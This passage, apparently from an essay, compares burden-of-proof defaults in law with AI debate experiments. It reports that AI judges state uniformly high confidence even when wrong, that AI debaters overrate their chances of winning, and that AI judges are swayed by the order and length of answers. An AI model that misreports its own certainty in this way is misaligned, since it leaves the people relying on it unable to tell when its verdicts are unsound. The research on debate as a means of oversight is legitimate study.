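Comparing states avoids some of these problems, and is possible because the Court left open whether states could choose a different rule. A bill report from the Washington State Legislature lists six that put the burden on school districts: Connecticut, Delaware, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey and New York. In *Burden Of Proof Under The IDEA*, Zirkel and Holben found that outcomes favoured parents more often in states that put the burden on districts, but the difference, though it looked dramatic, was small in practice. When they removed New York, an outlier, the difference reversed and slightly favoured the districts. They concluded that the burden has no forceful effect on outcomes. This is fairly good evidence that any general effect is small, because a rule that changed many decisions should show an effect even without New York.

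The absence of declared ties may mean that O'Connor was right and ties are rare. Or officers who are close to undecided may choose a side and write a confident decision, which is also safer on appeal. Legal advice encourages choosing a side. Zirkel (2013), in *Who Has the Burden of Persuasion in Impartial Hearings*, recommended that officers rely on the burden only when they have carefully found the evidence to be in equipoise. In *Stephens v Cannon* (2005), the English Court of Appeal similarly treated deciding an issue on the burden of proof as an exceptional step for a judge who has tried and failed to reach a finding. This is sensible advice for an ordinary dispute about who said what, but in a technical dispute it pushes a judge to make a finding from evidence she does not understand.

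### What mock jurors do with an instruction

Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so researchers give groups of people the same evidence with different instructions. One difficulty is that many jurors do not understand the instructions. For *Are Juries Fair?* (2010), Cheryl Thomas showed 797 serving jurors in England a filmed trial in which the main issue was self-defence. Only 31% fully understood the directions in the judge's legal terms. A written summary raised that to 48%.

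The wording of the standard of proof also affects verdicts. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985) gave mock jurors in a civil case one of the three American standards: "preponderance of the evidence", "clear and convincing evidence" or "beyond a reasonable doubt". Stricter standards led to more verdicts for the defendant, as the law intends, when the researchers expressed the standards as probabilities of 51%, 71% and 91%, but not when they used the usual legal definitions.

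David Schwartz and Christopher Seaman (2013) gave mock jurors a more technical question, whether a patent was invalid. All the jurors saw the same evidence and arguments, but those who needed only a preponderance of the evidence found the patent invalid significantly more often than those who needed "clear and convincing" evidence. Lay people can therefore respond to an instruction on the standard of proof even when the subject is unfamiliar.

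Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr (1988) came closest to testing what happens when adjudicators are stuck. They had mock jurors deliberate in small groups. Groups that started out evenly split were much more likely to acquit than convict when instructed to convict only beyond reasonable doubt, but showed no such lean when instructed to apply the preponderance standard. The reasonable-doubt instruction seems to have acted as a tie-breaker, perhaps because jurors arguing for acquittal could cite it. This depended on a visible disagreement, and a reviewer who works alone has no colleagues whose disagreement would show her that the case is balanced.

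People also resist deciding on probability alone. Gary Wells (1992) asked students about a bus that had run over a dog. In one version, the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the buses on that road. In another, a witness who was right 80% of the time identified the bus as blue. Both groups put the chance that the company was responsible at about 80%, but fewer than one in ten held it liable in the first version, against about two thirds in the second. A reviewer may be just as unwilling to decide an unresolved case on how often people in similar cases turn out to be right, even if she has the figure. She has less to decide under a fixed rule that the agency loses unresolved cases, because the legislature has already weighed the probabilities.

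### Choosing between two experts

Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, argued in a 1901 *Harvard Law Review* article that courts call experts because jurors lack the knowledge to decide technical questions themselves. When the experts contradict each other, the jurors have to choose between statements "founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own", which requires the knowledge they lack. Hand wanted a neutral tribunal of experts to advise the jury on the general scientific questions.

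In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), Scott Brewer, a philosopher and law professor, examined how a judge who is not a scientist could choose between conflicting experts. She can try to assess the science herself, but she lacks the training. She can look for contradictions in an expert's reasoning, but competent experts will usually avoid obvious ones. She can compare credentials, but in a serious dispute both sides will have impressive ones, and she would need some expertise to know which credentials count. Or she can go by demeanour, which a good performer can fake. Brewer concluded that a choice made on these grounds is often arbitrary, even when it happens to be correct, and that due process requires something better. He favoured giving the decision to somebody with both scientific training and legal authority.

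Lay judges can still find sound reasons to trust an expert less, for example if he never looked at the logs for the day in question or changed his figure under cross-examination. But such cues are nearly always available, so a judge nearly always has some reason, however weak, to prefer one expert, and a tie rule seldom applies, as in *Bufkin v. Collins*. A default for technical disputes would need to cover judges who prefer one expert without good grounds, but they are the least likely to notice that it applies to them.

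### People judging AI debates

Experiments on debate between AI systems measure how often a less-informed judge picks the right answer, which the researchers know. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly from New York University's debating team. They argued over hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read, and could show the judge short quotations. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 sessions in which a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

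Later results were mixed. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on similar questions and reported accuracy of 88% for human judges and 76% for AI judges, compared with 60% and 48% without debate. A larger study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit was unreliable when the debaters had no hidden text to quote, so the judge had the same information they did. That resembles a dispute in which the operator has handed over all its records but the reviewer cannot understand them.

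For the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known technology such as mirror life. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human judges, spread over five versions of the experiment, chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start from a false belief about the general topic.

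| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People who questioned a single consultant | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72% | 48% |

Reading a debate moved people away from false beliefs by a statistically significant amount, but they started from a low point and may have finished no more accurate than a coin toss. The percentages imply about 90 judges in that group, so their final score of 58% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Their lead over the people who questioned a consultant could also be due to chance.

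The judges' confidence is more informative than their average accuracy for deciding when to apply a default. Carro and colleagues pooled two of the human conditions, in which judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. The 27.6% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, which implies that the rest were right about 56% of the time.

If an agency treated every judgment below 85 as unresolved, almost three quarters of its disputes would go to the default. In the overpayment example, the agency is right in 60% of the cases the reviewer cannot follow, so always ruling for the agency in those cases would be correct about as often as these judges' hesitant guesses. Ignoring the judge's view is therefore much less of a drawback than it appears.

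People do not always recognize when they cannot resolve a dispute. Michael and colleagues scored judges so that giving an honest probability earned the best result on average, with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who admitted not knowing by answering 50% at the start and stopping would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in the debates and −1.24 in the human consultancies, where long sessions and misplaced confidence lowered their scores. Even in the debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

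### AI judges that never report doubt

The AI judges in the 2026 study scored highly before any debate because they had mostly learned the facts in training. The study is therefore a poor guide to a dispute over one woman's payslips, which no model has seen. It is more useful as evidence of what AI judges do when they are wrong.

In one version, Carro and colleagues grouped a human judge with two AI judges, one of which was instructed to hold a false belief. The human judges' confidence rose with their accuracy. The AI judges reported confidence between 84 and 89 at every stage, whether their accuracy was rising or falling, and those instructed to hold the false belief were right less than a third of the time. If an agency told such a judge to apply the default whenever it was unsure, the judge would almost never do so.

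Panels of AI judges did not solve this. The panels had three or seven members to avoid ties, so they could never report an even split. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, the judge in the minority switched sides 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Accuracy fell because judges with correct views often gave way. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. Groups of people who simply voted improved more, from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. A legislator who wants to know when a case is close would probably learn more from a split vote among independent judges than from an agreed verdict.

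AI advocates are no better at signalling doubt. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on six policy motions between ten AI models and privately asked each debater how likely it was to win. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones, although the true average in a two-sided contest is 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up rating their own chance at 75% or more. When identical models debated each other and knew their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates still rose to 57.1%. Telling debaters to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise to about three points.

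A judge can't use an AI advocate's confidence as evidence, and she should not expect a losing advocate to concede. The finding also raises a concern about prover-estimator debate, which relies on one debater to state accurate probabilities. However, estimating one's own chance of winning is a different task, and the models were older and had no training in the protocol.

### How each experiment treats an undecided judge

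| Experiment | What the judge reports | What an undecided judge can do | Instruction on the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A probability for each answer | Report 50%, or pay a small penalty for another round | None, but judges may place burdens on the debaters |
| Carro and colleagues | One statement, with confidence from 0 to 100 | Pick one anyway and report low confidence | Some AI judges keep an assigned belief unless the debate gives strong reasons to change it |
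| Prasad and Nguyen | A winner, with a confidence rating | Pick one anyway and report low confidence | Each motion gives both sides a burden of proof |

Michael and colleagues thought about stalemates more than the others did. They hoped that a judge who can report uncertainty would at least avoid being confidently wrong. As a fallback, they suggested having judges decide a debate only when one side has positively proved its answer. They recognised that this gives up much of the appeal of the 2018 proposal, in which unrefuted arguments stand. Their experiment did not compare the two rules.

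When both sides have a burden of proof, as in Prasad and Nguyen's motions, the hardest cases are those where neither side meets its burden. The judge still has to name a winner, but the motion doesn't specify which side should win.

The instruction to the AI judges in the 2026 study works much like a burden of persuasion, because the side that disagrees with the assigned belief loses unless it gives strong reasons. The judges followed it closely. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93% of the time when its assigned belief was true and 8% of the time when it was false. This suggests that an AI judge may follow a default so closely that the arguments hardly matter, which would be as bad as ignoring the default. But the researchers assigned the belief and gave the instruction together, so the belief alone could explain the effect.

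### The first answer, the longer answer, the confident answer

When a judge has no good reason to prefer either side, small irrelevant features can decide the case. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked AI models to compare pairs of similar answers, both written by the same model, in both orders. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75% of pairs, and GPT-4, the best judge at the time, did so in 30%. In a separate test, they padded answers by repeating points in different words. Two of the three models chose the padded version more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time.

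Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists. Carro and colleagues had the two debaters write at the same time because judges in their earlier work had favoured whoever spoke second. Length also still sways AI judges, as the critic's increasingly long objections did in the debate-training experiment of August 2026. Prasad and Nguyen found that the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although they had tried to balance the topics. Their study cannot show whether this came from the motions themselves or from judges tacitly presuming against change, as Whately thought people should. They also found that AI judges sometimes gave identical debates different verdicts, and they cite work in which verbose, highly confident arguments persuaded models to accept falsehoods.

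A bias of this kind works as an unstated default. Suppose the AI judge in the overpayment example cannot tell who is right in 300 cases, and picks whichever side comes first in 70% of them. The agency always goes first because it made the claim. The written rule cancels any debt the judge cannot resolve, but the judge never reports that it cannot decide, so the agency wins 210 of the 300. Of the 120 people who owe nothing, 84 have to pay. Each decision comes with reasons, and nobody reading a single file could tell that the speaking order had decided it.

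Zheng and colleagues suggested running the comparison in both orders and calling it a tie unless the same answer wins twice. If the judge's two verdicts are independent, this check would catch 58% of the stuck cases, or 174 of the 300, and send them to the written default. Each side would win about 63 of the other 126 by luck. More repetitions would catch more of these. The check can also expose a human reviewer's bias if two reviewers read the same file in different orders.

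Swapping the order of the arguments does not remove differences in their length or confidence. An agency could set equal word limits, or have a separate model rewrite both arguments in the same flat style before the judge reads them. However, that model may drop a crucial detail when it simplifies an argument.

### What a test of defaults would need

None of these AI debate experiments varied who loses when the judge cannot decide. The mock-jury studies varied the related standard of proof, and in *Schaffer* the burden changed only because of how the litigation unfolded. A proper test would keep the debates identical and change only the instruction. It would tell one group of judges that the agency loses if they cannot decide, tell another that the person loses, and give a third no rule.

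A test of whether judges apply the default would need some cases that judges can resolve and some that they demonstrably can't, with the truth known in both. Before giving a verdict, each judge would say whether she could tell who was right. This would distinguish judges who never notice that they can't decide from those who notice but ignore the default. The resolvable cases would reveal judges who use the default to avoid reading a difficult file.

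The sample would need to be larger than in most of this research. If judges are stuck in 30% of cases, and changing the rule changes the verdict in a third of those, verdicts would shift by only 10 percentage points overall. Reliably detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes about 390 judges per group, so two groups would need more people than all five human conditions of the 2026 study combined. A null result from a smaller experiment would be weak evidence, just as 65 hearing decisions are weak evidence about *Schaffer*.

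Testing AI judges would be much cheaper. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 AI judgments and have published their data and code, which cover 200 debates with known answers. Researchers could rerun those debates under the three instructions, in both speaking orders, with judges allowed to answer "cannot tell". They would also need new questions, because a judge that learned the answers in training is rarely unable to decide.
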